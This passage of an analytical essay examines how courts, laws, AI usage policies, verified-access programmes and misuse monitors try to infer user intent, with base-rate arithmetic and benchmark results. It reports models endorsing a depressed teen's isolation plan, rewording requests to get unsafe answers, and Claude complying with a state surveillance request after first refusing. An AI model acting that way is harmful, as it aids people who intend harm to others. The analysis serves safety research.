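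Most of the claims do not depend on what OpenAI wanted. Florida's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes cases where a company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the design claim on whether ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or riskier than its benefits justify. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* counts ten claims, including one for fraudulent misrepresentation, where OpenAI's state of mind would matter more.

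The complaint cites a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark to support its claim that OpenAI had warning. Clark tested how chatbots responded to troubled teenagers' proposals, and reportedly found that 90% of the time they supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom. Results like this could help show what a developer should have known, but not what it intended.

Florida's criminal investigation, opened in April, is much harder to support on the facts. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier claimed that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, but the helper must generally intend the crime to happen. A campus guide would not be guilty of murder for telling Ikner when the union was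 busy. A person who had heard all of Ikner's questions might well have suspected him, but suspicion is not the intent this rule requires.

OpenAI says ChatGPT merely provided factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product. A victim's widow replied that free speech law does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

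The argument about facts is strong for any one answer, since a library could have supplied most of the facts, but it is weaker for the whole conversation. Librarians do not hear one visitor ask about notoriety, crowds and handguns and then keep helping. OpenAI has shown it can act on such signs by reporting the Florida man who described his plan to kill his former girlfriend.

In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would make prosecutions easier. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that a company would be liable when its AI product "participates" in a crime, whether the company owns, controls or only distributes the product. The law would target companies with "practical control" over matters such as training and safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or suspension from doing business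 in Florida. Legislators are unlikely to consider the proposal before March 2027.

Under this proposal, the user's purpose could make the company a criminal. A murderer's question is part of a crime because of what the murderer intends, and the company may have innocently answered the same question for thousands of other people. The word "participates" could also cover a map that shows a robber the way to a bank. A company that distributes somebody else's model may have no chance to see the conversation.

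The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office has not published the full wording, so it could still include a mental element. Uthmeier seems to think that intent matters. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him asking "What intentionality was there?" about company executives, and reports that he also asked how aware they had been of the crimes. Awareness would be a better basis for a law than intent. Legislators could require proof that the company knew, or consciously ignored signs, that a particular user was planning a crime, and that it kept helping. This would cover a company whose reviewers had read Ikner's alleged messages and done nothing, but not one that answered a single question about a handgun.

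The civil lawsuit has moved slowly. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

### Enforcement by December 2026

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October 2026, but not under its new AI act. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, under the state's older law on deceptive trade practices and a law to protect children online. The petition also alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users", a subject the AI act covers. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $10,000 per violation. The maximum under the AI act is much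 higher.

One likely reason is that intent is hard to prove. Under the older law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims misled people, without showing that anyone at the company wanted users to hurt themselves. Other possible reasons are that the AI act does not apply to conduct before 2026 and would have required 60 days' notice, and that Attorney General Ken Paxton relies heavily on the deceptive practices law. Crowell's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes his office's use of that law against Netflix and WhatsApp in May.

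Outsiders cannot easily tell how often Texas has used its AI act without going to court, because a company that receives a notice and fixes the problem within 60 days never appears in court. National authorities in the EU have been able to fine companies for breaches of Article 5 since August 2025, by up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but it is also unclear whether any had done so by December 2026. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but it used privacy law and did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone.

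## What AI companies' usage policies forbid

AI companies' usage policies, unlike the Texas act and Article 5, apply directly to a user who wants to harm someone else. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024. Anthropic's policy covers everyone who submits input to its models, including people who use Claude through another company's product. It also makes anyone who builds or runs an AI agent on Claude responsible for what the agent does.

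### What the clauses turn on

The policies use several different tests, as some sample bans show:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Sexually explicit material | Child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated | Hate speech |
| Act | Opening a new account to get around a ban | Real-money gambling | Getting around safety filters |
| Consent | Tracking people without their consent | Using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could pass for authentic | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
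| Authorisation | Exploiting a flaw in a computer system without the owner's permission | Reselling direct access to OpenAI's models without its approval | No clear example |
| Effect | Police tools that impair civil liberties | Unreviewed automated actions that materially affect someone's rights | Unsupervised automated decisions that seriously damage someone's rights |
| Purpose | Compiling a dossier on someone in order to harass them | Law enforcement or intelligence purposes, without OpenAI's approval | Impersonating someone in order to deceive |

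It is hard to tell whether some clauses depend on purpose. Google's ban on sexually explicit content seems to be a content rule, but its example is content created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Anthropic bans products that use manipulative techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", where "to" could refer to the developer's aim or only to the result. European lawmakers removed the same ambiguity from Article 5 of the AI Act by writing "with the objective to or the effect of", and Anthropic could do the same.

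### Gathering facts about a person

Anthropic's clearest rule based on intent covers personal information. It forbids users to compile dossiers on people, or to unmask anonymous ones, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Of the three people looking for the same woman's address, only the violent former partner breaks this rule, even if Claude would give the process server and the adoptee the same answer.

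The word "surveil" makes Anthropic's ban wider than the American stalking statute. The insurance investigator who only wants to watch a claimant doesn't violate the statute, but he breaks Anthropic's policy if he has Claude compile her daily habits so that he can watch her.

Another clause in the same section doesn't mention purpose. It forbids tracking a person's movements, communications or online activities without their consent, even through data collected earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns software companies that searching stored logs or chats to follow individuals also counts as tracking. A process server who asks Claude to work out when the woman leaves home each day may therefore break the policy, even though the errand is lawful.

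The section makes exceptions for journalism, authorised security research, and legal research and analysis by police or courts, among other things, but only if the work does not serve one of the forbidden purposes. This condition is useful against someone like Dadig, who had a podcast and could have called himself a journalist. But it could also exclude a real reporter who asks Claude to trace a minister's undeclared houses. She wants to expose him, which will harm him, and if that counts as "harm to the target", the exception does not cover her. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean this, and a sentence saying that reporting in the public interest is not harm would settle the matter.

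The policy has no general exception for research. A sociologist who studies an online harassment group can rely on the exception for anonymised or aggregated analysis, but not if her work requires profiles of named members.

OpenAI instead forbids users to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". This rule applies whatever the user's aim, so its effect depends on what counts as private. If a home address is private, all three searchers break the rule, because the woman has authorised none of them. If an address in a public register is not private, none of them breaks it, and OpenAI has to rely on its separate ban on harassment to stop the former partner. The profiling agent that Chen and colleagues described would be a hard case, because it turns harmless public facts into a revealing profile.

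In principle, Anthropic's dossier clause is better at separating misusers from legitimate users. OpenAI's is easier for a reviewer to apply, because hardly anyone who profiles a stranger has that stranger's permission. The wording may matter less than how each company trains its models, since both ChatGPT and Claude refused the address searches in Dupré's test.

### Uses that no clause names

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't mention market manipulation or abusive lawsuits. Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, falls under their general bans instead. Anthropic forbids users to violate any applicable law or take part in fraudulent schemes, OpenAI forbids "illicit activities" and fraud, and Google forbids content that facilitates violations of law.

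A usage policy that bans illegal activity in general also adopts the law's requirements about a person's state of mind. Suppose a trader asks an AI model for software that places large orders and cancels them quickly. To decide whether he has broken the ban, a reviewer has to determine whether he means to cancel the orders when he places them. Prosecutors had to answer the same question about Coscia, but they had the exchange's records, which the reviewer doesn't.

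Abusive lawsuits fit these clauses even less well, because suing out of spite is generally lawful if the claim is sound. A reviewer could apply the bans on harassment and intimidation instead, but read literally, those bans would also stop much ordinary legal work. As Justice Stevens pointed out, nearly every litigant means to harm the other side, and a firm letter from a lawyer is supposed to worry the recipient.

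Other clauses cover some of these lawsuits regardless of motive. Under Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses, anyone who uses Claude to prepare legal documents for an individual to sign or file must have a qualified person review them first. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes legal submissions without human review. A debt collector that filed thousands of claims without anyone reading them would break OpenAI's rule, whatever its aim. Such rules should improve the quality of filings, but a lawyer acting out of spite can still review a complaint and file it.

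Usage policies can leave spoofing to their general bans with little harm, because the statute defines it precisely. A specific clause would help with abusive lawsuits. It could borrow from the European Directive's list of warning signs and forbid, for example, using a model to bring several cases over the same matter in order to raise an opponent's costs. The clause would still depend on purpose, but reviewers would know what to look for.

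### What a contract can do that a statute cannot

A prosecutor must prove a stalker's intent beyond reasonable doubt. An AI company can close his account on much less:

| Company | When it may act |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It suspects that the user may have violated the policy |
| OpenAI | It reasonably believes that withholding access is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else |
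| Google | It confirms a violation, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions |

In November, Anthropic lowered its threshold for acting on usage policy violations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that the 2025 version allowed the company to act if it "learned" of a violation. The new version also adds warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, which previously ranged from slowing a user's access to ending it.

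The milder penalties matter because suspicion is often wrong. In the earlier fitness studio example, five suspicious acts raised the chance that a customer was a harasser to about 20%. No court would convict on that, but a company could suspend the account on suspicion. If it suspended 100 people on the same evidence, about 80 would be innocent, so a warning would be a better response.

A company can also forbid things that a legislature cannot. In *Counterman*, the First Amendment limited how Colorado could punish threatening messages, but it does not limit a private company's rules in the same way. Anthropic can therefore ban erotic chats between adults, and OpenAI can ban honest campaign emails.

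Companies can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic's current policy is the fifth version since September 2023, by Rijo's count, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) calls the revision yearly. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. By comparison, Parliament took almost nine years to remove the need to prove intent to distress from the English offence of sharing intimate images. A company that finds a clause too vague or too strict can reword it within a year. Anthropic says most of its latest changes only clarify existing rules, but Cornelißen points out that a clarification can still have consequences, because customers and legal departments can now hold a software company to the explicit text.

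An AI company cannot fine or imprison anyone for breaking its policy. It can report a user to the police, as OpenAI did in Florida, but otherwise its main sanction is withdrawing access. The user can then switch to another company's model or run an open one at home.

Losing access can be serious for an innocent customer, though, such as a small business that has built its product on one model. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account.

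Google notifies users of confirmed violations and lets them appeal through a link in the restriction notice. OpenAI also accepts appeals and promises to "work to make things right" after a mistake. Anthropic's policy does not mention appeals, although the company has accepted them through a form on its support site. None of the three policies provides for an independent reviewer or a chance to see the evidence.

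An innocent user who appeals a decision about their purpose also has to prove what they were thinking, a burden that usually falls on prosecutors. The process server can send the company his court papers, but the adoptee may have only her own explanation, and a stalker could write the same one. Companies that act on suspicion should at least tell users which requests caused it, except where that would help someone evade detection or endanger a victim.

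Anthropic's automatic safeguards may block an answer while the user is working, but its policy says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Separating blocks from accusations reduces one downside of blocking. It is sensible for categories defined by intent, where many of the people whose requests look suspicious will have done nothing wrong.

### How two companies redrew the line on political campaigns

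Rules on political campaigning show how much a usage policy can change in two years. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. The user's purpose mattered little, since a sincere volunteer and a paid propagandist both broke the rule by asking for a campaign speech.

Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found its earlier restrictions on political uses too broad, because they also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it banned deceptive or disruptive political uses, along with voter and campaign targeting. The 2026 version dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo reports, and focused on deception and election interference.

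OpenAI still forbids "political campaigning" and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning more narrowly than the phrase suggests, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to plan events, analyse data or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to create campaign emails, run public chatbots or decide which voter should get which message.

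Take a woman who is running for her town council:

| What she asks for | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech asking people to vote for her | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5,000 honest emails, each adapted to the voter's profile | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if she obtained the data properly | Forbidden, even if she reads each one |
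| Letters of support from invented residents | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI restricts political use by scale, as an objective proxy for the risk that AI will flood an election with propaganda. It says the restriction is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. Scale is easier to observe than honesty, since OpenAI can see a customer generate thousands of messages through its systems. But if a candidate asks for one email and pastes it into a mailing program, OpenAI sees only one email. The restriction has also confused at least one user, who asked in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's forum, what "scaled use" meant and whether it covered firms that send fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns. OpenAI's help article now lists campaign emails among its examples of forbidden use.

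Anthropic's policy uses deception as the criterion instead. A new section bans fake accounts, fake news outlets, hidden sponsors and networks of websites that pose as independent, whether the aim is political or commercial. Anthropic says it has seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run such networks. The section combines rules that had been scattered across the policy.

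This approach treats the honest candidate better, and it mostly avoids the question of why someone wants to influence an election. An investigator can check whether the residents in a letter exist. Anthropic may not be able to tell from the conversation alone, because a candidate could say that real supporters asked her to draft their letters. A request to invent 200 residents with different names and writing styles would be much harder to explain.

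### Hacking and the owner's permission

Criminal law has struggled for years with tools that serve both attackers and defenders. A program that searches a network for weak passwords helps a burglar of bank accounts and also the bank's own security staff. Lawmakers tried to separate them by purpose:

- Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001, covers making or supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the person intends someone to commit such a crime with them. It expressly leaves out authorised testing and protection.
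- Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who make or supply a tool intending someone to use it for hacking. It also covers those who supply one believing that such use is likely.
- Section 202c of the German criminal code covers preparing certain data crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them.

The British rule worried people who publish security tools, because they may believe that a criminal will probably download one. German researchers had a similar fear, because their law could be read as covering any program suitable for hacking. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law covers a program only if its developer made or altered it for crime and that purpose is outwardly visible.

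The basic hacking offences avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on whether the computer's owner gave permission. Anthropic's hacking rules rely on the same test. Users may not look for flaws in a system, bypass its security controls or install monitoring tools on it "without authorization". They may test systems they own, systems whose owner has agreed, and systems covered by a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws and pays them for it.

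Rules based on authorisation allow different people than rules based on purpose. A hired tester who takes malicious pleasure in breaking into banks is within the rules as long as he stays within his contract, while a volunteer who probes a hospital's website without permission breaks them, even if he hopes to warn the hospital about a flaw. This is harsh on the volunteer, but hospitals have good reason to object to strangers experimenting on their systems, and they can invite such help by publishing a disclosure policy.

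OpenAI focuses more on what the user does. It bans the "compromise, or breach of another's system", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity", and sets out no general exception for authorised testing. Google bans content that facilitates malware, but may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, or where benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm.

Permission is easier to check than purpose because there is usually a document, such as a contract or a published bug bounty page. But the AI model has access only to what the user pastes into the conversation, and a criminal can forge a letter of permission in minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore now do part of the check on the user's account instead of in the conversation.

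### How verified access works

A verified-access programme loosens a model's safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
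| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a company that tests banks' security wants Claude to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A group that attacks its own organisation or a client to test the defences is called a red team.

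1. One of its administrators applies for Red Team Access and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. The applicant may also have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie.
2. The company supplies evidence that it does this work. One recognised accreditation is enough, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, describe its services publicly and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.
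3. It confirms that it has certain security controls, including background checks, and describes how it will use Claude.
4. If Anthropic approves, an administrator turns on the access for a limited group of staff. If the group exceeds 75 people, everyone loses the access until the company is back within the limit.
5. The company applies separately for permission to serve the banks. Its staff must review whatever the banks receive, and the banks may not prompt the model themselves.

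In-house teams need different evidence, such as confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic decides on Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

Even after approval, all tiers exclude extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and "any request with stated malicious intent". The last exclusion affects only people who state their malicious intent. Members generally must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations with an existing exemption do not have to. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

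An earlier description of the programme invited applications from Anthropic customers with "a legitimate defensive purpose". The current version calls for much more evidence from third parties, such as registries, accrediting bodies and clients. This largely replaces a question about aims, which reviewers cannot answer, with questions whose answers they can look up.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers called Blue and Red. It supports defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that patches work, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and, since 1 September, have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. Those without one go back to ordinary access.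 The passkey makes it harder for a criminal to steal an honest researcher's account, but it doesn't show what the user intends to do.

OpenAI also uses the contract to give customers such as security firms a reason to watch their own staff. Except for some government bodies, customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim as a result, and the usual limits on their liability do not apply.

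Both companies run similar schemes for biology, where work on a vaccine can resemble work on a weapon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers adjusted safeguards to applicants who meet its criteria. For trusted access to biology research, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". The purpose requirement resembles Lord Sumption's test in *Hayes v Willoughby*, since a reviewer can check whether the stated purpose fits the other facts. For example, a request for help with tumour viruses makes sense from a cancer institute but would need explaining if it came from a marketing agency.

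### What a checked identity proves

AppSec Santa (2026) published a security researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon. The researcher's purpose was presumably the same both times, but by the afternoon Anthropic had learned who the researcher was.

Identity works as evidence because criminals are less likely than professionals to apply under their own names and pass the checks. Suppose that one in 100 people who want help with exploits is a criminal, and that criminals are a tenth as likely as other applicants to pass verification. About one in 1,000 approved users would then be a criminal, or about 20 in a programme that approved 20,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

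Some of those 20 could have excellent credentials. In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. An identity check would have confirmed that both worked in security. It would have been more useful after the crime, when investigators could have used it to match the pair's requests to their names.

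Another approach is to limit what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a powerful model directly. Some of Anthropic's security products therefore run the model in the background and return only a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested patch, so a customer cannot ask for an exploit. This reduces the need to judge purpose. It still matters that customers scan only code they own, because a list of flaws would also help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code.

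Verification leaves out many people with good intentions. Anthropic's programme excludes users of its free plan. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living does not qualify for the tier designed for that work. A new testing firm may have skilled staff but no accreditation, public record or full year of trading. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym may not want to hand over a passport. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI has also tightened its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, which could exclude honest defenders because of where they work.

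OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for other researchers with beneficial projects. This friction is easier to justify for work that could help someone start an epidemic than for routine security testing, where attackers already have many other tools and delaying defenders leaves real systems exposed.

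A company could extend the same idea to address searches. Some American states license process servers, so a model could help those who prove that they hold a licence and have papers to deliver. This would be better than refusing everyone, but it wouldn't help the adoptee, who can't use a professional licence or an employer's word to prove why she is looking for her mother.

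## How well monitoring can detect purpose

Most people who use an AI model have never been through a verification programme, so to stop the former partner without stopping the adoptee, a company has to infer each person's purpose from what they type and do. Probability limits how well any monitor, human or automated, can do this.

### Why a good detector mostly flags innocent people

The limit comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

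Odds of misuse after a signal = odds of misuse before it × the signal's likelihood ratio

The starting odds depend on the base rate, the share of conversations or accounts that involve the forbidden use. The likelihood ratio is again how many times more often the signal appears in harmful use than in legitimate use.

In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 address searches came from people who meant harm, so the starting odds of harmful intent are 10 to 990. If all 1,000 people type the same sentence, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 10 to 990 no matter how good the classifier reading it is.

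A fact from outside the message could change the odds a great deal. If court orders to stay away from the woman were 500 times as common among the dangerous searchers as among the others, finding such an order would raise the estimated chance of harm from 1% to about 83%. But the AI company usually has no way to find one.

When harmful requests do look different, a low base rate is the next problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) provides a real figure to work with. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. That is 20 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

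| | Broke the rules | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 19 | About 10,000 | About 10,019 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 989,980 | About 989,981 |

The detector misses only one violation, yet fewer than one in 500 of its flags is correct. Its likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 1, or 95. For half of its flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 50,000. To reach that ratio while still catching 95% of violations, a detector could wrongly flag only about 19 of the 999,980 innocent conversations.

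No single signal is likely to be that good, but the ratios of independent signals multiply. Two independent detectors with a ratio of 95 each have a combined ratio of about 9,000, and a conversation that both flag has a 15% chance of being a violation. If three flag it, the chance is about 94%, and all three still flag 17 of the 20 violations. Independence is hard to achieve because three programs that read the same text will probably make the same mistakes. A novelist who asks for a forged campaign letter as part of a plot might set off all of them. A payment record or a tip from another company is more useful because it comes from a different source.

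Searching a smaller group also helps. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting. If all 20 violations are among those 5,100 conversations, the same detector would produce only about 51 false alarms, and more than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

That is probably too optimistic. A detector can have a low overall false-alarm rate because it correctly ignores recipes and homework, but it will make more mistakes when every conversation is about an election. The number of innocent election conversations also grows when the stakes are highest. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. At that share, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms per million conversations. Unless violations increased as well, fewer than 4%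 of its flags would be correct.

The 0.002% figure is uncertain. It amounts to about five conversations in a sample of 250,000, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.0047%. A larger sample would narrow that range but would still miss people who hid their purpose. If a candidate falsely says that real supporters asked her to draft their letters, the analysis will probably count her conversation as innocent. The true rate may therefore be much higher than the estimate, and nobody can tell how much higher from the conversations alone.

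The figure is also for Claude's consumer app. Businesses and programmers can connect their own software directly to the model, and some of the largest abusive operations Anthropic has found used such connections.

### Testing models on purposes that users state

OpenSafeIntent, the benchmark with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, measures how well a model responds to a purpose that the user reveals, which is easier than detecting one. Uppaal and colleagues added four rewordings of each ambiguous version, which brought the 115 tasks to a total of 805 prompts. They scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 1 but gave unsafe answers a 0.

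The best of the 20 models, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the mean for all of them was 0.42. A perfect average wasn't realistic, because a model can give little safe help with a malicious request. But scores were also poor without those requests. The lower of each model's scores on the benign and ambiguous versions averaged only 0.44.

Models most often failed to stay safe across all three versions in two areas, privacy (which includes identifying and tracking people) and hazardous substances. In privacy they also did poorly on usefulness, but they gave useful, safe answers to many of the ambiguous requests about hazardous substances.

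Rewording a request without changing its meaning gives no evidence of the user's purpose, so it should not affect whether the answer is safe. The study tested this with sets of five wordings of the same ambiguous request. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. An innocent user could therefore miss out on a useful answer because of how they phrased the request, and a malicious user could reword the request and try again.

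General answers to ambiguous requests were not reliably safe either. The graders judged 58% of them unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models instead turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the graders judged only 19% of the answers unsafe.

Some of the unsafe answers came from models that could recognise the risk. The researchers took ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. A developer can work on making a model's answers match its judgement without getting better at inferring purpose.

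These scores warrant some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, which may have raised its own score, and an AI grader scored the answers. The grader's ratings on a four-point harm scale differed most from human ratings on the ambiguous prompts, which matter most here. The prompts are also synthetic and stand alone, while a real user might reveal more over a long conversation.

### Training classifiers to infer intent

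Most safety classifiers read a prompt and label it safe or harmful. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether a classifier does better if it first describes what the user is trying to achieve.

The researchers first trained a set of classifiers and used it to select difficult prompts, those it rated as 35–65% likely to be harmful. Human annotators read each prompt, wrote one sentence about the user's intent and rated the harm. The researchers used the resulting 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts to train classifiers in several ways. In the simplest comparison, a model that learned to write the intent and then the label clearly outperformed one that learned only the label.

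Their best classifier was trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward only if its label was correct, and a larger one if its description of the intent also matched the human's. Although it was built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, it had the highest average score on five outside benchmarks, ahead of much larger general models and several specialised safety classifiers. Training on intent corrected some cases where a cover story had disguised a harmful request, and others where an alarming word had made a harmless request look dangerous.

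*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) found something similar for the models that answer users. Training them to state the intent behind a request before responding made them harder to fool with disguised requests.

Companies should use these improvements. But the annotators in the first study inferred intent from the prompt alone, without asking the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted, so the classifier learns to reproduce a careful reader's guess. That works when a harmful request is wrapped in fiction or flattery. It cannot distinguish the process server from the former partner, because a careful reader could not tell them apart from their prompts.

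Careful readers also disagree about which prompts are harmful. When several people annotated the same prompts, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the prompts were harmful, that would mean agreeing on about 78% of all the prompts. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases, so people would agree more often on ordinary messages. But a company most needs an answer in hard cases, and the human judgements used to train and check the classifier are uncertain there.

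### From refusal to the police

Companies do not rely on one classifier. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several layers of protection against violence, and each can draw on more information than the one before. Applied to the former partner, they might work like this:

| Layer | What it draws on | What it might reveal about him |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own response | The conversation so far | His reason for asking, if he gives one |
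| Automated detection | The content and behaviour of many users | Whether his request resembles known abuse |
| Patterns over time | Long conversations and earlier ones | That he has asked about the same woman for weeks |
| Human review | The flagged messages and their context | Whether his interest looks obsessive or practical |
| Police | Court records, witnesses and other companies' data | The order against him and the messages he sent her |

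OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may find worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so trained staff review what the systems flag. If the staff find a serious violation, OpenAI can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

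Layering automated checks makes the base-rate problem manageable. If reviewers need five minutes for each conversation that the election detector flags, reading all 10,019 would take about 835 hours per million conversations. A second check that kept 90% of the real violations and only 2% of the false alarms would leave 17 real violations and 200 false alarms, which would take about 18 hours to read.

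Human reviewers at the final stage also make mistakes. If they judged 90% of each group correctly, they would confirm 15 violations and wrongly accuse 20 innocent users, so most of the people accused would be innocent even after three fairly accurate stages. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company should not treat a reviewer's agreement with a classifier as proof.

The last layer is different because police can obtain evidence that never passed through the chatbot. In the Florida case, the texts the former girlfriend had kept were far better evidence of stalking than another classifier would have provided.

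OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible, because someone may plan an attack without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. This is sensible, but more people who are just angry, frightened or writing fiction will meet the criteria each time OpenAI drops a required detail. A mistaken report can do more harm than a mistaken ban, because it can send armed officers to someone's home.

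### What exposed the operators that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the surveillance and fraud cases, the requested task was often ordinary, and the best evidence of purpose usually came from the material around the request.

Claude compiled profiles of Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders and Tibetan Buddhists for a group of accounts that Anthropic linked to a Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation. The names alone were weak evidence of purpose, because a religion reporter might want profiles of the same people. The templates used for the profiles made the evidence much stronger, because they called for each person's scandals and for "抓手", a term that Chinese officials use for exploitable leverage. One user also disclosed that they worked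 as an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Another operator, a Chinese state security bureau, used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a guide to the process for colleagues. The guide included an instruction for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. In a related case, a user asked for a report that named ten private citizens for "control", a category that included intercepting people on their way to file complaints. Claude refused at first but complied when the user asked again. The request had made the purpose plain, so the failure was in how Claude responded to that evidence rather than in detecting it.

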